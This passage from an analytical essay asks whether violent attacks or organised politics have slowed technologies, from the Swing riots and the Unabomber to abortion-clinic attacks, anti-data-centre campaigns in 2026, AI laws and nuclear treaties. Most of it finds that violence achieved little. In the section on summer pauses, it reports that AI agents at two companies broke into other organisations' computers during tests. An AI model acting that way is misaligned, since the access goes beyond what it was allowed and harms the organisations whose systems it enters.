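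The rioters gained little from the reform. The Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the English population, but farm labourers still could not vote. Two years later the new Parliament cut the poor relief that many of them depended on.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a former mathematics professor who lived alone in a cabin in Montana. He had no organisation or accomplices. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs injured 23 people and killed three: Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, who ran a timber industry association. In June 1993 he badly injured the geneticist Charles Epstein and the computer scientist David Gelernter within two days of each other. His only demand that anyone could meet was that a newspaper print his long essay against technology.

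The Washington Post printed Kaczynski's manifesto in September 1995, on the advice of the FBI and the attorney general. It was the only concession he won in 17 years of bombings. His brother recognised the ideas and the style and told the authorities, which led agents to arrest Kaczynski the following April. He spent the rest of his life in prison.

Nothing suggests that Kaczynski slowed computing or genetics. Epstein and Gelernter both went back to work. About half of American adults were using the internet by 2000, and in 2001 scientists published a first draft of the human genome. Nobody has measured whether fear of Kaczynski kept some students out of these fields, but if it did, the loss was too small to notice in fields growing so quickly. The parcel that killed Murray was addressed to the man he had replaced, which also shows how little removing one person mattered.

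### Sabotage for animals and the environment

The Animal Liberation Front, which began in Britain in 1976, and the Earth Liberation Front, which followed in 1992, were networks of small secret groups with no membership lists and no leaders who could give orders. Anyone who damaged property for the cause and took care not to hurt people could claim an attack in the network's name, so the attacks fall somewhere between organised and individual violence. The two networks had killed nobody in the United States by 2002, when the FBI estimated that they had committed more than 600 crimes there since 1996 and done more than $43 million of damage.

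A few attacks closed their targets for good. In 1997 arsonists burned down a horse slaughterhouse in Redmond, Oregon, and it never reopened. But other American plants kept killing horses for another ten years, until state laws closed the last of them. Dealers then sent the animals to Mexico and Canada.

Owners with more money usually rebuilt. In 1998 arsonists did about $12 million of damage to the Vail ski resort in Colorado to protest against its expansion into forest where lynx might live. The resort opened the new slopes about 15 months later. In 2001 arsonists who objected to genetically engineered trees burned down a plant research centre at the University of Washington, which the university later rebuilt. The fire also destroyed endangered plants that other scientists were growing to return to the wild. From December 2005 federal prosecutors charged more than a dozen people with these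 and other attacks, and most of them pleaded guilty.

### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Animal-rights campaigners came closer to destroying Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in 1999 and demanded only that the company close. It had public leaders and held many lawful protests, but some supporters made threats and damaged property. In February 2001 masked men beat the managing director, Brian Cass, outside his home.

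The campaign seriously harmed the company's finances. Its share price collapsed, its bank withdrew, and the British government had to let it open an account at the Bank of England because no commercial bank would take it. The company moved its financial headquarters to the United States, where in 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed listing its shares at the last moment.

Unlike a lone attacker, SHAC could also bargain, because a business that stopped dealing with Huntingdon could expect the campaign to leave it alone.

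Governments eventually broke the campaign. A 2005 British law made it a crime to threaten or harm a company's business partners to damage animal research, and in 2006 the US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. An American jury convicted six campaigners that year. In 2009 a British judge sentenced seven more to between four and eleven years in prison for conspiracy to blackmail. SHAC disbanded in 2014. Huntingdon's sales had roughly doubled between 2002 and 2007, and its laboratories still test on animals under other owners.

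Small family businesses were less able to hold out. A farm that bred cats for British laboratories closed in 1999 after a long campaign. In 2005 a family that bred guinea pigs announced it would stop, after years of threats and the theft of a relative's remains from a churchyard. Cambridge University gave up plans for a primate laboratory in 2004 because of rising costs, including security. Oxford's builders withdrew from a similar project the same year, but the university found others and opened the building in 2008.

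These closures did not reduce animal research in Britain as a whole. The number of procedures on animals rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 3.7 million in 2008, mostly because scientists bred more genetically modified mice. The number might have risen faster without the campaign, but there is no evidence of this in the trend.

### Scientists who stopped

Intimidation drove some scientists out of animal research. Michael Podell, a veterinary scientist at Ohio State University, received death threats over his experiments on cats and left the university in 2002. In August 2006 Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote to activists that they had won and that he would stop working on monkeys, and asked them to leave his family alone. Activists had demonstrated at his home, and others had recently left a firebomb meant for a colleague's house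 at an elderly neighbour's door.

In those cases the people making the threats got what they wanted, which shows that fear can change what scientists do. But other researchers at UCLA carried on. After someone set fire to the car of one of them, David Jentsch, in 2009, he organised a public rally in favour of animal research that drew hundreds of people. Ringach, who had given up his own experiments, became one of the best-known defenders of such work. The university obtained court orders to keep activists away from its staff, and in 2008 California passed a law to protect researchers.

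Reports of individual cases probably miss part of the effect, because some students may quietly choose another subject, and nobody seems to have counted them. To measure how much research the threats prevented, someone would have to compare fields or universities that were attacked with similar ones that were not, as economists have done for anti-abortion attacks.

### Attacks on abortion clinics

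Opponents of abortion have attacked American clinics since the 1970s. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, counts 11 murders, 42 bombings and 200 arsons since 1977. People acting alone committed most of the early attacks. In the 1980s organised groups began blockading clinics, and an informal network called the Army of God openly supported violence. The attackers had a clear aim, to stop abortion, so it is possible to check whether they achieved it.

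*Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010), a working paper published in an economics journal the next year, measured what happened after the first serious attack in each of 140 counties. Most were arsons, bombings or attacks with a foul-smelling acid. It compared the number of abortions and abortion providers in each county before and after the attack, using changes in other counties to account for national trends.

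In counties with attacks, the number of abortion providers per woman of childbearing age fell by 6–9%, and the abortion rate fell by 8–9%. Both stayed lower for years. The fall in abortions was no larger where attacks did more expensive damage, and it also happened in counties with many other clinics, so fear probably mattered as well as the loss of buildings.

However, most of the missing abortions took place elsewhere. The abortion rate rose in neighbouring counties within 50 miles of an attack, by enough to offset about two-thirds of the fall. The estimates are imprecise, so the rise may have offset all of it.

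Birth records provide a separate check, because they list a mother's home county wherever she travels. If an attack prevented abortions altogether, more babies would be born about seven to eleven months later. Births in the counties with attacks rose by about 1% in those months, or just under 6,000 extra births in all, and then returned to normal. Abortions in the same counties fell by between 46,000 and 70,000 in the year after an attack, so only 8–13% of the women who did not have an abortion there gave birth instead. The extra births came entirely from counties where clinics were already scarcer, since women who had other clinics within reach used them.

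Jacobson and Royer concluded that the attackers had failed. Their study compared places, so it could miss an effect that reached the whole country at once, such as doctors in Oregon giving up abortions after reading about a murder in Florida. The timing of attacks was also not random, but the results barely changed when Jacobson and Royer allowed for local trends, state laws and voting, or compared only counties that had an attack at some point.

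Murder may have had a much larger local effect than arson. In the three counties where the first attack was a murder or attempted murder, the number of providers outside hospitals fell by more than 75%. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and Jacobson and Royer warn against reading much into the figure. A later case also suggests a large local effect. In May 2009 a man acting alone murdered George Tiller, the only abortion provider in Wichita, Kansas. Tiller's family closed his clinic, which left the city without a provider for almost four years, until a new clinic opened in the same building in 2013. Two doctors who had worked with Tiller moved their practice to New Mexico, and women who could travel could still get abortions outside Wichita.

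The attacks also led to new laws and prosecutions. In 1994 Congress made it a federal crime to use force or obstruction to keep people from a clinic. Enforcement has since weakened. The National Abortion Federation's *2025 Violence & Disruption Report* says that President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under this law, and that the Justice Department announced it would use the law to protect clinics only in "extraordinary circumstances". The violence has continued. Ms. Magazine's *‘Barrage of Harassment, Intimidation and Violent Attacks’ on Abortion Clinics* (2025) reports three arsons and 296 threats of death or harm in 2023 and 2024.

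### Where violence got results

Violence got results mostly where the target was small, fixed in one place and hard to replace. How long the results lasted depended on what alternatives owners and customers had.

| Target | What people could do instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking frames, 1811–12 | Employers could pay the knitters more | Higher pay for a time |
| Shearing machines, 1812 | Other mill owners could buy them | Machines spread |
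| Threshing machines, 1830 | Farmers could go back to threshing by hand | Far fewer machines for years |
| Computing and genetics, 1978–95 | Other researchers could carry on | No visible effect |
| Huntingdon Life Sciences, from 1999 | The company could find money abroad and help from the state | The company survived |
| Guinea-pig farm, to 2005 | Laboratories could buy from other breeders | The farm closed and research continued |
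| Abortion clinics, 1976–2000 | Women could travel to other counties | Most of the missing abortions moved |

A farmer who gave up his threshing machine lost little, because he could have the same grain threshed by hand, but the owner of a shearing mill would have lost his business to a competitor if he had given up his machines. AI companies are much more like the mill owner, since a company that stops would fall behind rivals that continue.

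The Lemóniz nuclear power station in northern Spain is the hardest case for the view that violence never stops a technology. ETA, an armed group that wanted independence for the Basque Country, attacked the project from 1977, killed three workers with bombs, and murdered two of the project's chief engineers in 1981 and 1982. Work stopped, and the station never opened. ETA's campaign was surely one reason, but huge peaceful crowds had also marched against the plant, and Spain was building more power stations than it could afford. In 1984 the government halted Lemóniz together with reactors elsewhere that ETA had not attacked. ETA also had many members and could keep up a campaign against a single building site for years. Spain still runs nuclear power stations in other regions.

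Lemóniz and the Swing riots show that violence can sometimes help block a project in one place. That might satisfy someone who objects only to a nearby data centre, but not someone who fears superintelligence.

The abortion study gives a rough idea of how much of a lost company's work others might take over. Neighbouring counties replaced about two-thirds of the lost abortions on one measure, and the birth records suggest that about nine-tenths still took place somewhere. In the earlier illustration, where superintelligence is ten years away and *k* is 0.5, similar replacement would mean that the complete disappearance of an AI company with 5% of the world's research delayed superintelligence by between nine days and a month. The true delay could well be shorter, because customers can switch to another AI company online, whereas women had to travel to another clinic.

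Local laws, like local violence, can move an activity elsewhere instead of stopping it. Jacobson and Royer point out that when American states required parents' involvement in a minor's abortion, abortions in those states typically fell by 15–25%, but births rose only slightly, if at all, because many of the young women went to neighbouring states. If a single city or state banned AI development, the work would probably move too.

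## What attacks and organised politics have changed

The April 2026 attacks prompted AI companies to increase security and may have led the police to watch AI's opponents more closely. There is no sign that the attacks slowed AI development or produced a law. In the same year, people who organised peacefully against data centres won dozens of local limits. They haven't slowed the industry as a whole either, and most of them were not trying to prevent superintelligence.

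### Guards and caution

AI companies had begun tightening security before the April attacks. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reports that during the November 2025 lockdown, OpenAI told staff to take off their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. Hindustan Times reports that 38.1% of the technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 26.8% in 2021. By 2025, Oracle, which runs data centres for OpenAI, had raised its spending by 85.5% to $5.6 million.

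By July 2026 some technology leaders were travelling with armed guards, and others had stopped talking about AI in public to avoid attention. Anthropic said it had security staff on duty round the clock, according to Entrepreneur's *As Threats Against AI Executives Surge, Tech Giants Are Beefing Up Security*. Some executives who used to warn that AI would destroy jobs had switched to describing its benefits, while still pushing ahead with more capable models. If they changed their tone because they feared attack, then that fear has reduced how much the public hears about the dangers from the people who know the technology best. But they may have changed it because they noticed how unpopular they were.

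Liferaft, a company that scans social media for large businesses, found that online threats against AI leaders and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. That period began more than a month before the attacks, so some of the rise may have preceded them. Liferaft also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells protection against such threats.

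### Monitoring of activists

Anthropic watches for protests near its executives and offices. Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, described this monitoring in The American Prospect, relying mostly on an interview with two of the company's security managers and a job advert. One of the managers, Keon Ellison, said an executive had been visiting a large city when the organisers of a nearby protest moved it to an earlier time. A monitoring service called samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's warning, and its staff rerouted the executive.

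That interview can't show a reaction to the 2026 attacks. It appears to be the recording offered in samdesk's *Inside a Modern GSOC*, and Security Magazine's *Inside a Modern GSOC* (2025) dates the event to June 2025. Knowing when protesters will fill a street is also a mild form of surveillance, since it doesn't require a file on any of them.

The job advert is more worrying because it doesn't separate lawful protest from crime. It is for an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, and it lists activism among them, alongside terrorism and crime. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". Some of the people it reported to the police were already on its list. A company that receives death threats has good reason to keep a record of who sent them, but people on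 a private list may never find out or get a chance to object. Boguslaw calls the approach "pre-crime", and says Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

He also reports that Anthropic, citing its own policy, refused to show police the messages in the August case, in which a man allegedly claimed to have bought a rifle. The police therefore had to rely on the company's description of them.

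### "Anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026 WIRED's *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* described more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. A New York intelligence bureau predicted that disruption from AI over the next five years could fuel large protests, some of which might turn into unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED could not find that term in any public guide to extremism from Homeland Security or the FBI.

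The civil-liberties objection is that the new category is too broad. It includes the Zizians, whom prosecutors have linked to several killings, but several fusion centres were also tracking town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centres, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*. Critics cited in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* fear that the police could treat peaceful opposition as a crime. A presidential memorandum adds to the worry by directing investigators of political violence towards groups with views such as "anti-capitalism". A resident who tells her council that a data centre only enriches billionaires might seem to hold such a view.

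The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates individuals who commit or intend violence and federal crimes, which is a much narrower job than monitoring everyone who dislikes data centres. Police do need to look for the next attacker, but such broad monitoring would make the few dangerous people harder to find among millions of harmless ones. The Counter Extremism Project recommends telling residents how much water and power a data centre will use and giving them a real way to appeal, so that lawful opponents don't conclude that peaceful protest is useless.

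The attacks were probably one reason the agencies wrote about anti-technology violence. The memorandum, the Zizian prosecutions and the growth of data-centre protests would also have drawn attention to the subject.

### The campaign against data centres

Opposition to data centres was growing fast before someone fired at Ron Gibson's door. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March 2026. It estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in those three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025.

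Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the free summary of that research, does not define "blocked" or "delayed". The difference matters because a delayed data centre can still be built. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a company that researches AI and tests it for weaknesses (Gizmodo, 2026), and it sells the full reports. Its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes its subject as the political risks of American data-centre projects. Customers are more likely to pay for news of a large risk than a small one. The figures may still be right, but outsiders would have to buy the reports to check them.

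Developers also announce far more than they build. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counts more than 430 gigawatts of announced capacity in the United States, over seven times what is under construction. Some of the projects counted as blocked by residents would have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity.

Election results are much easier to verify. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a higher count of 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio.

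Several of the measures that voters passed against data centres apply only to facilities above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it claims that every place that voted against the industry either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) also overstates it, since the article identifies only six or more places that voted for an outright ban and a halt to planned facilities. One of the strictest measures was in Kansas, where voters banned for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

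Opponents of data centres also won higher offices. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium, was elected governor of Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after advertisements that called his opponent "the face of data centers". Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against interpreting such wins too simply. The president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, so some of these candidates might have won without mentioning data centres.

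Organised politics has changed less at state level. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. By September, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had launched a moratorium on the largest new data centres. After the election, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) estimates that those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity.

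### Bark and bite

The organised campaign has not stopped the building boom. Cleanview, a company that tracks construction from satellite images, found that developers started work on 8.4 gigawatts of data centres between July and September 2026. That was 28% less than in the previous quarter, which had set a record, but 55% more than a year earlier. October was the second-busiest month ever. The United States now has 58 gigawatts under construction, nearly as much as the 65 already operating.

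Even the 28% fall depends heavily on when three very large buildings were started. A reader of Cleanview's newsletter pointed out that they made up more than a third of October's total. If developers had started them a month earlier, the fall would have been only 14%.

Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, called the opposition "more bark than bite, so far" in a note to investors quoted in Asianet Newsable's *The AI Buildout Has A New Problem, And It’s Not Nvidia* (2026). She wrote that many restrictions are temporary and that only one of 16 states that considered a statewide moratorium passed a bill through its legislature. She expects most of the damage to fall on projects planned for 2028 and later, because they still need permits and power.

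She also found that developers were starting to pay for consent. Amazon and Google had each announced about $1 billion of investment in communities, and she expects developers will have to guarantee that households won't pay for new power lines. Residents' groups can make such deals because, unlike a lone attacker, they can offer to drop a lawsuit or stop opposing a permit.

Such deals may satisfy residents, but the companies still get their computers. Even outright bans in some states might not do much to change that. If the nine states blocked everything planned within their borders and developers moved three-quarters of it elsewhere, which is a guess, American plans would shrink by about a tenth. A cut of that size might delay some AI training but would not prevent any.

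### AI laws and the summer pauses

Laws on AI itself are closer to what safety advocates want. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI, co-sponsored it. Hochul signed a similar law in New York, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a narrower law in August 2025 that bans AI from acting as a therapist.

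All three laws predate the April attacks, so the attacks can't have caused them. Organised campaigners can claim some of the credit, but they got less than they wanted. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after much of the industry lobbied against it, and Anthropic endorsed the milder one that he later signed. None of the three laws bans building a superintelligence. The same month Hochul signed hers, President Trump issued an executive order meant to curb state regulation of AI.

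Failures inside AI companies led to the most visible slowdowns of 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its newest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both companies had found that their own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The pauses are therefore not evidence that firebombs or marches work. Public pressure may have made the companies more willing to pause, but the break-ins are enough to explain both decisions.

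### What the order of events can't prove

If we credit the attacks with whatever happened next, we can reach almost any conclusion, including that they wrecked the campaign against data centres. After March, the growth in opposition groups nearly stopped. Data Center Watch had counted 437 more groups in one quarter, but by September its total had risen by only ten, to 843, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The value of blocked and delayed projects fell by almost half, from about $130 billion in the first quarter to $68 billion in the second, and developers started building at a record rate.

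But opponents held 142 protests in 42 states over one weekend in July and then won nearly every local vote in November. By April there may have been few disputes left without an opposition group, or Data Center Watch may have changed how it counts. Later figures also show that cancellations doubled. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. The earlier figure of $68 billion was slightly higher because it included delays as well as cancellations.

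A person who checks enough figures will usually find a striking change. Suppose that ten unrelated figures each have a one in ten chance of jumping in any quarter, whatever else happens. The chance that at least one of them jumps in the quarter after an attack is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The only two attacks came four days apart, so there is no second quarter to compare with the first. A better study would compare councillors who voted on a data centre in April 2026 after hearing about the Gibson shooting with similar councillors who had voted a week earlier. If the two groups voted differently, the shooting probably had some effect.

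The effect of the peaceful campaigns is similarly hard to measure, because people organise where their neighbours are already angry. In November, 77% of those voting on the measures rejected data centres, but we can't tell how many of them campaigners had persuaded. We don't need statistics to know that the votes produced the limits, though, because a measure becomes a rule when voters pass it. Citizens, not officials, had introduced more than half of the measures, and many of the votes would not have taken place without those citizens.

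### Money, promises and elections

The industry has far more money than its opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and chose the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act as its first target. Capital B reports that Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 midterms, although he gave it to Republicans and conservative groups as well as to candidates who favour AI. An opposition group, Data Center Resistance, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns on the ballot measures by about 100 to 1.

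If that estimate is roughly right, the money achieved very little, since the industry lost 40 of 41 votes. Money probably matters more in Congress, where a bill can fail in committee without most voters hearing of it. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* argues that popular reforms stall unless politicians face electoral pressure to pass them. In 2013, for example, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a Senate bill that would have extended the checks failed with 54 votes when it needed 60.

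Support for AI regulation could go the same way. Two-thirds of Americans want more of it, but a senator can safely ignore them unless some of them change their vote over it. Data centres already create that pressure, because residents can see the buildings and blame someone for their electricity bills. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so its opponents must either persuade people to vote on a danger they can't see or ally with people whose main complaint is the price of electricity. Those allies may stop campaigning once the companies agree to pay for the power lines.

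Politicians can also offer something that looks like regulation. In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed an unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It might lead to useful audits, but a company that breaks it would face only embarrassment, and a senator could cite it as a reason not to legislate.

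### Nuclear weapons as a precedent

Yudkowsky cites the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent for an international limit on superintelligence. In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 or 20 countries would have nuclear weapons by 1975, but nine have them today.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. Five may keep nuclear weapons for now, provided they negotiate towards disarmament. The others promise not to build any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear materials, and in return they get help with nuclear power. South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them before it joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

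The treaty has also failed several times. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and built their own weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons still have thousands of warheads.

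The treaty may not account for all the successes. Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Some countries would never have wanted a bomb. Peaceful campaigners had more visible influence on an earlier agreement, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which followed years of protest about radioactive fallout. But governments negotiated the terms, and the Cuban Missile Crisis had just frightened them badly.

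A ban on superintelligence would have to meet a much higher standard than limits on nuclear weapons, where having nine armed countries instead of 20 counts as a success. If Yudkowsky is right, a single country that built a superintelligence would kill everybody. Suppose 30 countries could build one, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise not to. On average fewer than two would cheat, which would be a good record for an arms treaty, but the chance that none would cheat is only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

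If only three countries were able to build it, the chance would be 86%. The calculation treats each country's decision as separate, although one country's cheating would tempt others. Even so, it shows why advocates care so much about controlling computer chips. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so governments could for now keep the number of capable countries small. That will get harder as researchers learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips and more countries learn to make their own.
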